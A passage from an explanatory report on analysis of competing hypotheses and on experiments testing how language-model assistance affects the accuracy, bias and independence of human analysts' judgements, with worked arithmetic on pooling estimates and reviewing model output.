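The corrected probabilities are 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. If subtracting would make a probability negative, a computer can find the nearest valid set instead. Dividing each original number by 1.2 is simpler and did slightly better in this trial.

Coherentization cut the average error for all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15 and almost eliminated the gap between the two groups. Averaging all 50 corrected answers then cut the error to 0.09, a total reduction of 61 percent. Averaging the answers of just three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging.

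The 61 percent overstates how much the analysts knew between them. Averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount, because random errors cancel out and the average approaches 25 percent for each tribe, which has an error of only 0.135 on this task. But the analysts' average had a lower error, 0.09, and larger groups of analysts ranked the tribes more accurately, while larger groups of random answers did not, so the analysts did contribute some knowledge.

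The task happened to favour cautious answers, because no tribe had more than a 46 percent chance. If one tribe had been 97 percent likely and the others 1 percent each, the equal split would have had an error of 0.36. An agency would need to test these corrections on many different problems before relying on a figure like 61 percent. An easy first step would be to ask three analysts for separate probabilities and check that each set adds up to 1.

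### Other trials

An earlier trial used a problem more like an investigation. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, gave 24 employees of a research company 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. The possible causes were a loading accident, static electricity and sabotage by a crew member. The researchers ordered the evidence so that the first half favoured the accident and sabotage, while the whole file slightly favoured static electricity. At the end, both the participants who used ACH and those who did not still had the most confidence in the loading accident. ACH made no significant difference to this anchoring on the early evidence.

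The researchers measured confirmation bias as the correlation between a person's confidence in a hypothesis and how favourably they rated the next batch of evidence for it. Among people with no analyst experience, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among experienced analysts, ACH made no significant difference (0.30 with it and 0.18 without).

This result has encouraged supporters of ACH, but it comes from 12 inexperienced people. The significance test counted each of them nine times, once for each combination of hypothesis and round, which makes the finding look stronger than it is. The trial found another modest benefit. When people read something into irrelevant evidence, those who used ACH treated it as confirming a hypothesis 52 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for those who didn't.

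In 2008 Lehner and colleagues published a paper with the same title and number of participants. The two papers should count as one experiment, although readers of later reviews could easily mistake them for separate support.

Karvetski and Mandel tried to make the evidence more realistic by presenting it much as intelligence reports do, with words such as "likely" and a grade for each informant's reliability. They asked 227 Canadians with university degrees to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Before the cases, participants stated what probability each expression meant to them, so the researchers could compare each participant's conclusions with what Bayes' theorem implied from that participant's own numbers.

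ACH brought no advantage on any of these tests of consistency. Both groups changed their minds too little and sometimes gave different answers to cases with the same structure. The ACH group also gave weight to evidence that should have had none, such as a report that left a 50 percent chance either way. The study's participants weren't analysts, and it couldn't measure accuracy because the cases had no correct answers.

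ACH training didn't benefit law students either. In 2020 Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 of them a case against a suspect and let them choose further evidence. Students with and without the training both chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, so there was little confirmation bias for ACH to correct. Only about a third of the trained students said they had used the matrix.

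The layout of the matrix may also matter. Some of the researchers who ran the tribal trial later gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same kind of evidence in three formats. Participants relied less on supporting evidence alone when the hypotheses ran down the side and the evidence ran across the top, the opposite of Heuer's arrangement. Most participants were young students, so it is unclear whether analysts would respond the same way.

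The same team then gave problems of this type to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets who were not using ACH. About two thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, 19 percent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 percent relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides took account of how credible the evidence was. Only 3 of the 9 who relied on contrary evidence did so, though nine people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Still, the results weaken the assumption that most analysts will consider only one side unless a procedure prevents it.

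Work on other kinds of support is harder to compare. In 2021 Stromer-Galley and colleagues compared flexible support for reasoning with a structured technique that had no matrix and let supporting evidence count, so a poor result for that technique wouldn't necessarily count against ACH. In an earlier study of 20 students, a version of ACH that also made people spell out their premises and answer critical questions led to more complete and explicit reasoning than ordinary ACH. The study didn't show that this version led to more accurate conclusions.

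A review of this literature found only six experiments on ACH and concluded that the method as a whole brings little or no benefit and may do harm. Mandel, a longtime critic of the method, took part in much of this research. But the trials by Cheikes's and Maegherman's teams, which he did not run, also found little benefit for experienced analysts or law students. A 2019 experiment by Whitesmith also found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. An agency would have good reason to drop the inconsistency score and keep the separate ratings of usefulness, the check on the most important items and the list of alternatives.

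### When a model fills in the matrix

ACH takes a lot of work. A matrix with seven hypotheses, about the most Heuer thought manageable, and 60 pieces of evidence has 420 cells to fill. A model can fill them quickly, and it might apply the rating scale more consistently than people do. In the tribal trial, only 1 of the 25 ACH users applied the scale consistently.

Some evidence suggests that models can do the rating. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) reports that language models accurately judged whether statements were consistent with each other. It compared GPT-4's ratings with those an earlier researcher had made by hand and found some large differences, but argues that even outdated models can outperform people. But checking whether two statements are consistent is easier than estimating how probable a factory's electricity bill would be if its press had broken,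 because the estimate depends on facts that neither statement contains.

The main new risk is that one mistaken belief in the model can affect many cells. Suppose a hypothesis has 20 ratings, each typically wrong by one point. If the errors are independent, some are too high and others too low, so the total is typically wrong by

√20 ≈ 4.5 points

If all the errors come from the same mistaken assumption and point the same way, the total is wrong by 20 points. The ranking doesn't change if the assumption affects every hypothesis equally. But a model that assumes idle trucks mean an idle factory will mark down the rival-customer hypothesis in row after row and leave the broken-press hypothesis alone, so a reviewer will see what look like 20 separate reasons against the rival customer.

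Using several copies of the model doesn't necessarily solve this. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for finding the causes of software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles. Several model "analysts" work in separate sessions with different techniques, such as asking "why?" repeatedly or comparing where a fault occurred with where it could have but didn't. Each must list at least one piece of evidence against its explanation or state that it found none. When analysts using different techniques reach the same explanation, the system counts their agreement as corroboration.

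That agreement is weaker evidence the more often the sessions make the same mistake. Suppose a second session agrees with the first 90 percent of the time when the first is right. If it would repeat a wrong answer only 20 percent of the time, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. If it tends to miss the same things as the first session and would repeat a wrong answer 75 percent of the time, the ratio is just 1.2. Investigators can estimate these rates only from past cases whose causes they know.

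*Analytica* (2026), which compares methods for making predictions with language models, found clusters of methods that largely agreed. It suggests that some may share reasoning patterns or biases from the same underlying model. Some also drew on the same evidence and differed only in the final step. The paper also suggests, more hopefully, that its best methods agreed because they were all getting closer to the truth. Both could be right, and the agreement alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

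Models don't reliably benefit from structured techniques either. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested 15 models on 988 cases reconstructed from sources such as research papers, company filings and accident reports, with the conclusions removed. The models proposed hypotheses either directly or after choosing from 12 structured techniques, including ACH. Another model compared the results in pairs to produce ratings like those of chess players, starting at 1500. The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60, and stronger models were no more likely to gain than weaker ones.

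Zhong and colleagues noticed one problem, "candidate compression", in which a model ends up with fewer possibilities after working through the techniques. That isn't surprising, since several techniques are partly meant to eliminate hypotheses. The experiment can't isolate the effect of ACH, because the models chose which techniques to use. It also scored qualities such as breadth and grounding in the evidence, but didn't check whether the true cause was on the list.

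Without the techniques, three models produced hypotheses that rated higher than those drawn from the original expert documents, so asking a model for the first list seems reasonable. The analyst should still add the dull explanations. In a survey, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers, and no type of model proposed null hypotheses, which say that the suspected effect doesn't exist, without prompting. For the pump factory, the equivalent would be that nothing is wrong and the workers are on their annual three-week holiday.

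Heuer defended ACH partly by saying that the matrix shows how the analyst reached the conclusion, because it reflects the analyst's own judgement. If a model supplies the ratings, the matrix shows the model's output instead, and the analyst may have looked at only a few cells. The analyst may also lose the main benefit found in the tribal trial, where people who rated the clues themselves became much better at recognising which ones were useful. That trial didn't involve a model, so it can't show whether reading someone else's ratings would have worked as well.

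One way to keep the analyst involved is to make the model's ratings provisional. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which a model finds evidence and proposes whether it supports or undermines a claim. A person can override these ratings, and no change the model proposes enters the working argument until a person accepts it. The program also records the assumption that connects each item to the claim, which a rating such as −2 does not show. For example, normal electricity use is strong evidence against the hypothesis that a press is broken only if the press uses much of the factory's power. An engineer who saw that assumption could quickly say whether it was true.

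Vink and colleagues demonstrated the program on an intelligence problem, where it identified evidence that didn't help decide between two competing judgements. They then tried it with four experts from consulting, product development, law and immunology. The experts distinguished between what a piece of evidence would show and how far they trusted it, a distinction that a single rating in a matrix can hide. A trial this small can show whether the program is confusing to use, but not whether it leads to better conclusions.

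### Testing models against analytic standards

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis by American intelligence agencies, including objectivity, independence from political considerations and claims that can be traced to their sources. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question proposed by an Air Force intelligence unit, asks how anyone could verify that a model meets these standards. It notes that a model can give different outputs for identical inputs and can invent its sources, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did the same.

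*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of published research, sets a similar standard. In a verified intelligence product, every claim has a traceable source, the stated confidence is accurate, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has checked for errors and hostile material. None of the papers it reviewed showed a system that fully met this standard, and it criticizes many of them for equating drafting a report with producing verified intelligence. This doesn't prove that current models would fail, since most researchers may not have tried to test all four requirements at once.

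Some tests cover parts of the work. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests whether models can extract technical traces of an attack from articles, match the attackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue of methods and write a summary that experts would find useful. The review, apparently describing this benchmark, says that models could produce structured drafts in the earlier stages, but that none wrote reports analysts would accept on who was behind a complex attack. That matches the German trial of deepCOM, where AI helped soldiers with short factual answers but made no significant difference to longer ones.

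An older study, *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models could find a plot scattered across many documents. It used three training exercises for analysts, each with 41 to 111 short reports, many of them irrelevant. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly summarised the reports and missed the hidden connections. The researchers then added a memory that grouped related reports into possible lines of investigation. On the smallest exercise, this method scored 0.81 out of 1 for picking out relevant reports, compared with 0.65 for a simple clustering program. The models' accounts also improved but remained superficial.

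That result is an outdated guide to what models can do. Part of the difficulty was that the models couldn't process all the reports at once, which is much less of a problem for current ones. But a repeat would need new exercises, because analysts have used these three for years and the solutions may be in a newer model's training data.

Even a high score on a new exercise wouldn't establish objectivity. Allen and Peterson point out that existing benchmarks measure almost exclusively whether a model can reach the right answer, and reveal little about whether it would keep that answer when the user wanted a different one. An agency that chose its model by such scores could therefore pick one that readily gives in to users. Their method of varying only the request could also test for independence from political considerations, by adding hints about what the minister hopes to hear.

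Calibrated confidence takes the longest to test because it requires many judgements with known outcomes. A reviewer can check one citation by opening it, but can't tell from one case whether "80 percent likely" was right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the events it rates 80 percent likely should happen. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, chance could easily produce a figure anywhere between 72 and 88 percent across 100 independent judgements at that rating.

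## Ways of working that keep human judgement independent

Investigators can control when they see a model's answers and in what form, even though they can't wait for a hundred settled cases to learn how far to trust it. The pump buyer's analyst could write down a view before opening the chatbot, ask it for questions or evidence instead of a conclusion, or have it criticize a finished draft. Experiments have tested most of these arrangements, with mixed results.

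### Judging first

The analyst first reads the file and writes down each hypothesis with a probability: 50 percent for a bearing shortage, 30 for a broken press, 10 for a strike and 10 for something not yet on the list. The analyst then gives the model the same file in a new session, without the list, compares the two answers, revises the probabilities and notes the reason for each change. This is meant to keep the analyst from anchoring on the model's first answer. It also records how much the model's answer changed the analyst's estimates.

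Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested how the timing of chatbot access affected 393 people's essays. Participants played city councillors deciding whether to drop lawsuits against a company in return for its help with water it had contaminated. They had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision. Depending on their group, they could use a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the time, the final third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents, and lost points for errors.

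| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The best order depended on the time available. With 10 minutes, people did better if they started with the chatbot, and those who got it only for the last few minutes did worst. With 30 minutes, people who began alone scored higher, although the differences weren't statistically significant. People who had the chatbot from the start gained little from the extra 20 minutes, while those who began alone came up with about two more arguments that no chatbot had given them.

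When participants had 30 minutes, late access to the chatbot had one clear benefit. It made their essays less one-sided. Zhi and colleagues measured this as the gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer, which was 3.42 for people who got the chatbot late and 4.41 for people who never had it. Both groups made about the same number of arguments. Some participants had argued only against the offer until the chatbot gave them points in its favour. But the task had no right answer, so we can't tell from the experiment whether more balanced essays led to better decisions.

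The trial by Everett and colleagues had a scoring key, and its results are less favourable to judging first. Overall scores were similar in both orders, but clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who judged first. The model alone averaged 87 percent, at least as good as either group, so the clinicians who judged first may have scored lower on those items because they relied on it less. The model also often echoed the clinician's first judgement, which an analyst can prevent by keeping that judgement out of the model's session.

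People may also defend an answer once they have committed to it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. More confident people were less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.58), even after controlling for whether each side was right. The study had only 27 participants. All of them gave a first answer, so we can't tell whether doing so made them less willing to switch.

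### Separate first, then pool

Recording judgements early matters more when several people work on a case. Suppose ten analysts estimate when the pump factory will resume deliveries, and each is typically wrong by 20 days. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by only 20 ÷ √10, or about 6 days. If all ten have read the same model's answer, they tend to be wrong in the same direction. When the errors of any two analysts have a correlation of *r*, *n* judgements carry as much information as this many independent ones:

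n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten analysts and a correlation of 0.5, that is

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 1.8

The average of the ten analysts' estimates is less accurate than the average of two independent estimates, and is typically wrong by about 15 days. Adding more analysts hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would only be as accurate as two independent ones. Three analysts who worked separately and whose errors correlate at 0.1 would be as accurate as 2.5 independent ones. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, so the analysts have to record their estimates before they see the model's answer or one another's.

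One can object that a good model might improve each analyst enough to make up for the lost independence. Suppose relying on the model halves each analyst's typical error to 10 days but raises the correlation from 0.1 to 0.5. The average of the ten is then wrong by about 7.4 days, compared with 8.7 if they had worked without the model. So the objection is right in this case. But the firm could do better still by averaging the ten separate estimates first and then combining that average with the model's own estimate. If the model is typically wrong by 10 days, its errors are independent of the analysts', and the firm gives each side its best weight, the typical error is

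(8.7 × 10) ÷ √(8.7² + 10²) ≈ 6.6 days

The firm gets the benefit of the model without losing the variety of its analysts.

The same formula applies to several models or several sessions of one model. They may add little if they make similar mistakes, as the similar theories from 25 models suggest.

Pooled human judgements can also help the model. According to *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, an article on a study of trainee doctors, models improved notably when given several doctors' combined diagnoses. An investigator could try this after saving the model's unaided answer. Without that saved answer, nobody could tell whether the model had reached a conclusion by itself or copied it from the pooled judgements.

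### Questions instead of answers

Analysts can also have a model generate questions for them instead of giving its own view, such as what else would stop trucks leaving, or what they would expect to see if the press were working. The analyst still has to produce the answer, which should reduce both anchoring and uncritical copying. In the experiment on new uses for car features, people given questions by the model came up with more varied ideas than people who edited its proposals.

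The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company, tested whether such questions reduce bias. Its *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports results from 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no model, and another could choose to consult Gemini Flash 2.5. A third had to send the model at least one message before answering each question. A fourth had to do the same with a "reflective" version instructed to ask open questions and not give answers.

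Each scenario tested one bias. In the sunk-cost scenario, for example, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. Some had paid $300 for the hotel and others $30, which shouldn't affect the choice because neither group could get its money back. The table leaves out the group that could choose whether to click.

| Bias and how BIT measured it | No model | Model that answered | Reflective model |
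|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: extra people keeping the hotel after paying more | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: extra people leaving the better taxi route after one bad trip | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring: shift in estimated daily US births after a high random number instead of a low one | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy: fall in people choosing a cheap subscription when a useless third option appeared | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |

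Direct answers reduced three of the biases and made the decoy effect much worse. The model identified the decoy and explained how it worked, but still recommended the option the decoy was meant to promote. None of the reflective model's effects in the table was statistically significant. People who used the reflective model and had paid only $30 were about 7 points more likely than those without a model to keep the worse room.

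The reflective version made people more consistent across two moral dilemmas, in which a person could save five lives either by diverting a train or by pushing a man in front of it. The gap between approval of the two actions fell from about 71 to 56 percentage points. BIT notes that some moral theories treat the two actions differently, so the smaller gap may not mean less bias.

The anchoring result may reflect the model giving people a better number to copy, while they remained just as prone to anchoring as before. About 9,900 babies are born in the United States each day, and the model could supply a figure close to that. An investigator wouldn't get the same help with a question the model can't answer correctly.

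BIT then took the model away and gave everyone new decoy and sunk-cost scenarios, about gym classes and a cinema ticket. The groups' answers did not differ significantly. A few minutes with either version apparently hadn't taught participants to avoid these biases or made them more prone to them. Months of daily use might have a different effect.

Many people dropped out, which weakens all these comparisons. Among those who started, 94 percent of the group without a model finished, compared with 70 percent of the group that had to consult a model and 65 percent of the group with the reflective one. BIT calculated that some of the effects could shrink substantially or even reverse in the worst case, where the missing people were the ones most likely to change the result.

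### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses which hypotheses to examine and the system gives evidence for and against each one, without recommending an answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with systems that "recommend and defend". For the broken press, a model might list the machine's age and the idle trucks as evidence for, and the steady electricity use and lack of a service call as evidence against. It would then do the same for the bearing shortage and the rival customer. This is meant to stop a recommendation from becoming the hypothesis that the analyst sets out to confirm.

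A system can attach numbers to the evidence. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a program that shows the weight of evidence for and against each possible diagnosis of a skin image. Weight of evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so the weights of independent items are added, whereas their ratios would be multiplied. An item with a ratio of 1 has a weight of 0.

The first experiments disagreed. In 2024 Le and colleagues found that people judged house prices better with evidence for several hypotheses than with a recommendation, and took no longer. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), Kornowicz then asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that various people earned more than the median income. Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true,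 0 if false). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

People who could call up evidence for and against scored 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people without AI and 0.17 for people who saw only a recommendation. These differences could be due to chance, and they don't support the idea that evaluative AI improves accuracy. Only 63 percent of participants opened the evidence in every round. When they explained their decisions afterwards, they mentioned about half as many personal characteristics as people without AI did, so removing the recommendation didn't make them examine each case more closely.

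Miller later helped to run a more detailed test. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. The AI advice, which the researchers had prepared with GPT-4, was right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy was similar whether people had recommendations, evidence without a recommendation or no AI. The researchers therefore examined how much evidence people required before saying yes. If *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* the share of false ones, and *Z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, the threshold is

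−½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A threshold of 0 is neutral, and higher values mean the person demands more evidence. The estimated starting threshold was 1.16. Recommendations lowered it by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which wasn't statistically significant.

With a threshold of 1.16, a detective of fixed, moderate skill (a sensitivity of 1 in the same theory) would accuse about 25 of every 100 guilty suspects and 5 of every 100 innocent ones. A fall of 0.19, to 0.97, would raise those figures to about 32 and 7. Benk and Miller call the fall in participants' thresholds a hidden bias, but the participants were so cautious to begin with that it moved them closer to neutral. Such a fall is harmful if accusing an innocent person is much worse than missing a guilty one, as it usually is in police work, but an analyst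 looking for early signs of an attack might welcome it. Benk and Miller's results don't firmly establish that the two designs differ, because the gap between falls of 0.19 and 0.09 is small compared with the uncertainty in each.

### A model as devil's advocate

In one approach, the analyst drafts a conclusion and a separate model session argues for the best alternative. This is meant to counter confirmation bias and, in a group, premature agreement. Human devil's advocates may not believe what they are saying, and they risk becoming unpopular when they challenge powerful colleagues. A model has no career to protect, but there may be no real reason behind its objection.

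The most encouraging experiment combined devil's advocacy with other help. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three strangers used a text chat to decide which of three job candidates was best. Each person had some information that the other two lacked, so the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. Detectives face a similar problem when one knows about a phone call and another about a train ticket.

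In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing the candidates' ratings. After each new message, it scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, it sent that kind of message. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 percent of these groups, compared with 32.6 percent of groups without the model.

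That is a large gain, but we can't tell how much of it came from the devil's advocate. A group also counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with the model had at least four times the odds of a unanimous vote. Some of the gain may therefore have come from winning over a last dissenter, which is nearly the opposite of what a devil's advocate is for. There is also some evidence of better reasoning. When the model wrote to the whole group, members shared an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without it. When it wrote to each person privately, the increase to 1.9 wasn't significant, though those groups chose the right candidate just as often.

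Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, groups with unequal power, in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In one condition, a model regularly posted counterarguments phrased as questions, which improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied. In another, the junior could also send objections privately to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, although the researchers had expected that hiding the source of the objections would protect them. The published results cover how people experienced the discussion, so they can't show whether the groups made better decisions.

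In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant welcomed a model's objections because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought the effort was pointless if the group would make the same decision anyway. An investigator shouldn't rely on objections alone, since people learned more from random examples than from examples chosen to contradict their guess. The pump buyer's analyst could ask the model for the best case against a bearing shortage and also read ten documents picked at random from the file.

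### Forced pauses

A forced pause makes people wait before they see the model's answer, in the hope that they will think about the problem themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups this kind of "cognitive forcing" with evaluative AI, because both are meant to make users consider the evidence for themselves.

In the best-known experiment, from 2021, Buçinca and colleagues let people see an AI's recommendation only after a wait or on request. According to Kornowicz, this reduced over-reliance but didn't improve performance compared with ordinary advice and explanations. That can happen if people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

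A pause probably helps more if people have something to do during it. People who got the chatbot late in the 30-minute essay task spent their 20-minute wait reading and writing. A ten-second delay before an answer appears gives an analyst time to form a hunch, but they may spend it on something else. Asking the analyst to type a probability first would take about as long and would give them an estimate to compare with the answer.

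### Recording what the model contributed

An independent judgement is of little use if the next reader can't tell which parts came from a person. A simple provenance rule would require an analyst to attach four facts to each important claim: who or what produced it, the exact prompt, which source a person opened, and what check they made. The label for the invented strike at the pump factory would read "Strike on 3 March; chatbot answer; no source opened." Anyone who copied the claim would have to copy the label too.

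The rule is meant to prevent error laundering. With such a label, police commanders in Birmingham would have known that the West Ham match came from Copilot and that nobody had confirmed it. The prompt matters too, because a reviewer who sees "find evidence of a bearing shortage" knows why all the evidence points one way. But analysts can't label influence they haven't noticed. If a model's summary made one explanation seem natural, an analyst may honestly describe the conclusion as their own. Readers will also probably stop noticing AI labels if nearly every paragraph has one.

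Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University in the United States, included disclosure among five proposals in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, which the CIA published in June 2026:

1. Separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts.
2. Reinforce or require dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques.
3. Use several models together with human judgement, so that analysts don't all converge on the same answer.
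4. Train analysts to recognise the limits of AI, such as hallucination and overconfidence.
5. Keep audit logs, add validation steps and review cases in which AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

Pfaff doesn't report a trial of any of these, though other researchers have tested parts of some. The second has the most evidence, but the results are mixed. ACH has done poorly in trials, while the model that facilitated hiring groups did well when tested as a whole. Experiments on the third show that mixing models can make product ideas more varied, but not that it makes an investigation more accurate. Evidence on the fourth is thin but discouraging, since wrong recommendations still misled doctors who had trained in evaluating AI output. The disclosure and audit proposals seem sensible after the Birmingham case, but one case can't show how often people would fill in the records honestly, or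 read them.

Pfaff states that AI cannot think, and adds that a language model will give the same answer if asked, but a model's description of itself is poor evidence of what it can do. Pfaff's proposals don't depend on the claim that AI cannot think, because even a model that reasoned well could lead a whole agency to repeat the model's occasional mistakes.

The CIA hasn't announced a settled rule on disclosure. According to The Cipher Brief, the agency's deputy director said analysts were still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite insights from AI.

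### What the extra steps cost

The obvious objection is that busy investigators won't put up with all this. Four of the experiments measured the extra time.

| Arrangement | Time taken | Time in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician judges first, per case (Everett and colleagues) | 688 seconds | 631 seconds with the model first |
| Evidence on request, per estimate (Kornowicz) | 52 seconds | 41 seconds with a recommendation |
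| Evidence without a recommendation, per decision (Benk and Miller) | 48.5 seconds | 28.9 seconds with a recommendation |
| Reflective model, whole survey (BIT) | 9 min 48 s | 9 min 49 s with a model that answered |

The clinicians' extra minute wasn't statistically significant, but when the researchers excluded people who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to a minute and a half and became significant. The reflective model took no longer than the one that gave answers, although both added nearly four minutes to a six-minute survey. Evaluative designs added the most time, making each decision between a quarter and two thirds longer, which is a lot for designs that haven't reliably improved accuracy.

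People also tend to dislike being made to think. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that interventions that encourage deliberation can reduce over-reliance but get worse ratings from users. An agency that chose its tools by user satisfaction might therefore remove these interventions.

Losing good advice may be a bigger problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made decisions with a model that was right 75 percent of the time. When they overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. More detailed interfaces changed how often people followed the model, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

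Simple arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model is right in 75 of 100 cases. If an arrangement makes people reject an extra 10 percent of its answers whether they are right or wrong, they lose 7.5 correct answers and fix 2.5 wrong ones. To break even, the extra rejections have to be three times as frequent among wrong answers as among right ones. In general, for a model that is right a share *p* of the time, the ratio has to be

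p ÷ (1 − p)

which is 9 for a model that is right 90 percent of the time. Lower reliance is therefore a poor measure of success, and the harm it can do grows as models improve. Judging first is easier to defend than most of the alternatives because it doesn't require anyone to reject anything. The analyst can record a probability, see the model's answer and adopt it completely, and the firm will still have a separate human judgement to pool or to score later.

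Saving time can also do harm that nobody notices straight away. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay on the website of the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Edmondson argues that platforms which reward speed and easily readable output can gradually make it harder for analysts to seek deeper understanding or hold back a judgement. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, thinks these pressures come from the structure of the systems and rarely show up as immediate errors. Edmondson proposes making "posture choice" explicit as part of professional discipline. The argument is plausible, and the essay-writing experiment fits it to some extent, since people who started with a chatbot gained little from extra time. But the pressures are hard to test for because they rarely cause immediate errors.

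INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2* proposes giving AI the tasks that people do too slowly and leaving judgement and accountability to humans. This works best when those tasks are easy to separate from judgement. In an investigation they often aren't, because a model that sorts documents also determines which ones the analyst will read.

An investigator could apply both ideas by deciding at the start which questions to think through before asking the model. The pump buyer's analyst might let the model find the date of the last shipment, with a link to the customs record, but spend ten minutes writing down hypotheses and probabilities before asking it why the shipments stopped.

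## How to check an inquiry the human could not have carried out

An analyst can write down hypotheses before asking a model only if they could investigate the question themselves. Suppose an agent reads 40,000 customs records and shipping notices in six languages, then reports that a rival customer has bought the pump factory's entire output. The analyst has one afternoon and reads two of the languages. They can still review the report, but their review may not make it more accurate.

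### When review improves the answer

Suppose the model is right in 90 percent of such cases. The reviewer corrects half of its errors but also changes 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Out of 1,000 cases, the model gets 900 right. The reviewer fixes 50 of the 100 wrong answers and spoils 45 of the right ones, which leaves 905 right. The review has raised accuracy from 90 to 90.5 percent.

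More generally, let *p* be the share of cases the model gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Then

accuracy after review = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

Review helps only if the corrections, (1 − p)c, outnumber the spoiled answers, ps. Rearranging gives the break-even condition, with the same ratio that applies when people reject more of a model's answers:

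c ÷ s > p ÷ (1 − p)

This reviewer's ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10 and they need 9, so they barely pass. The table shows what happens if the same reviewer checks weaker and stronger models.

| Model alone | After review | Ratio the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.5% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 9 |
| 99% | 94.6% | 99 |

The reviewer helps a great deal with the weakest model and does real harm with the strongest, despite being equally skilled in both cases. With the model that is right 99 percent of the time, even a reviewer who caught every error would lower accuracy if they still changed 5 percent of the right answers to wrong ones.

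The condition treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but often they aren't. If missing an error does *k* times as much harm as spoiling a right answer, the ratio the reviewer needs falls to p ÷ (k(1 − p)). For police checking accusations from a model that is 99 percent accurate, with *k* at 10, it falls from 99 to 9.9. A reviewer also doesn't always have to supply the right answer. The pump buyer's analyst may not know why the trucks stopped, but can notice that a crucial customs record is from the wrong year and send the report back.

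An organisation would struggle to learn from experience whether its reviews help. It would need roughly 30,000 reviewed cases with known outcomes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain from 90 to 90.5 percent. It could learn much faster by measuring *c* and *s* separately, which would mean giving reviewers a few hundred old reports whose outcomes are settled, some right and some wrong, and counting how many of each they change.

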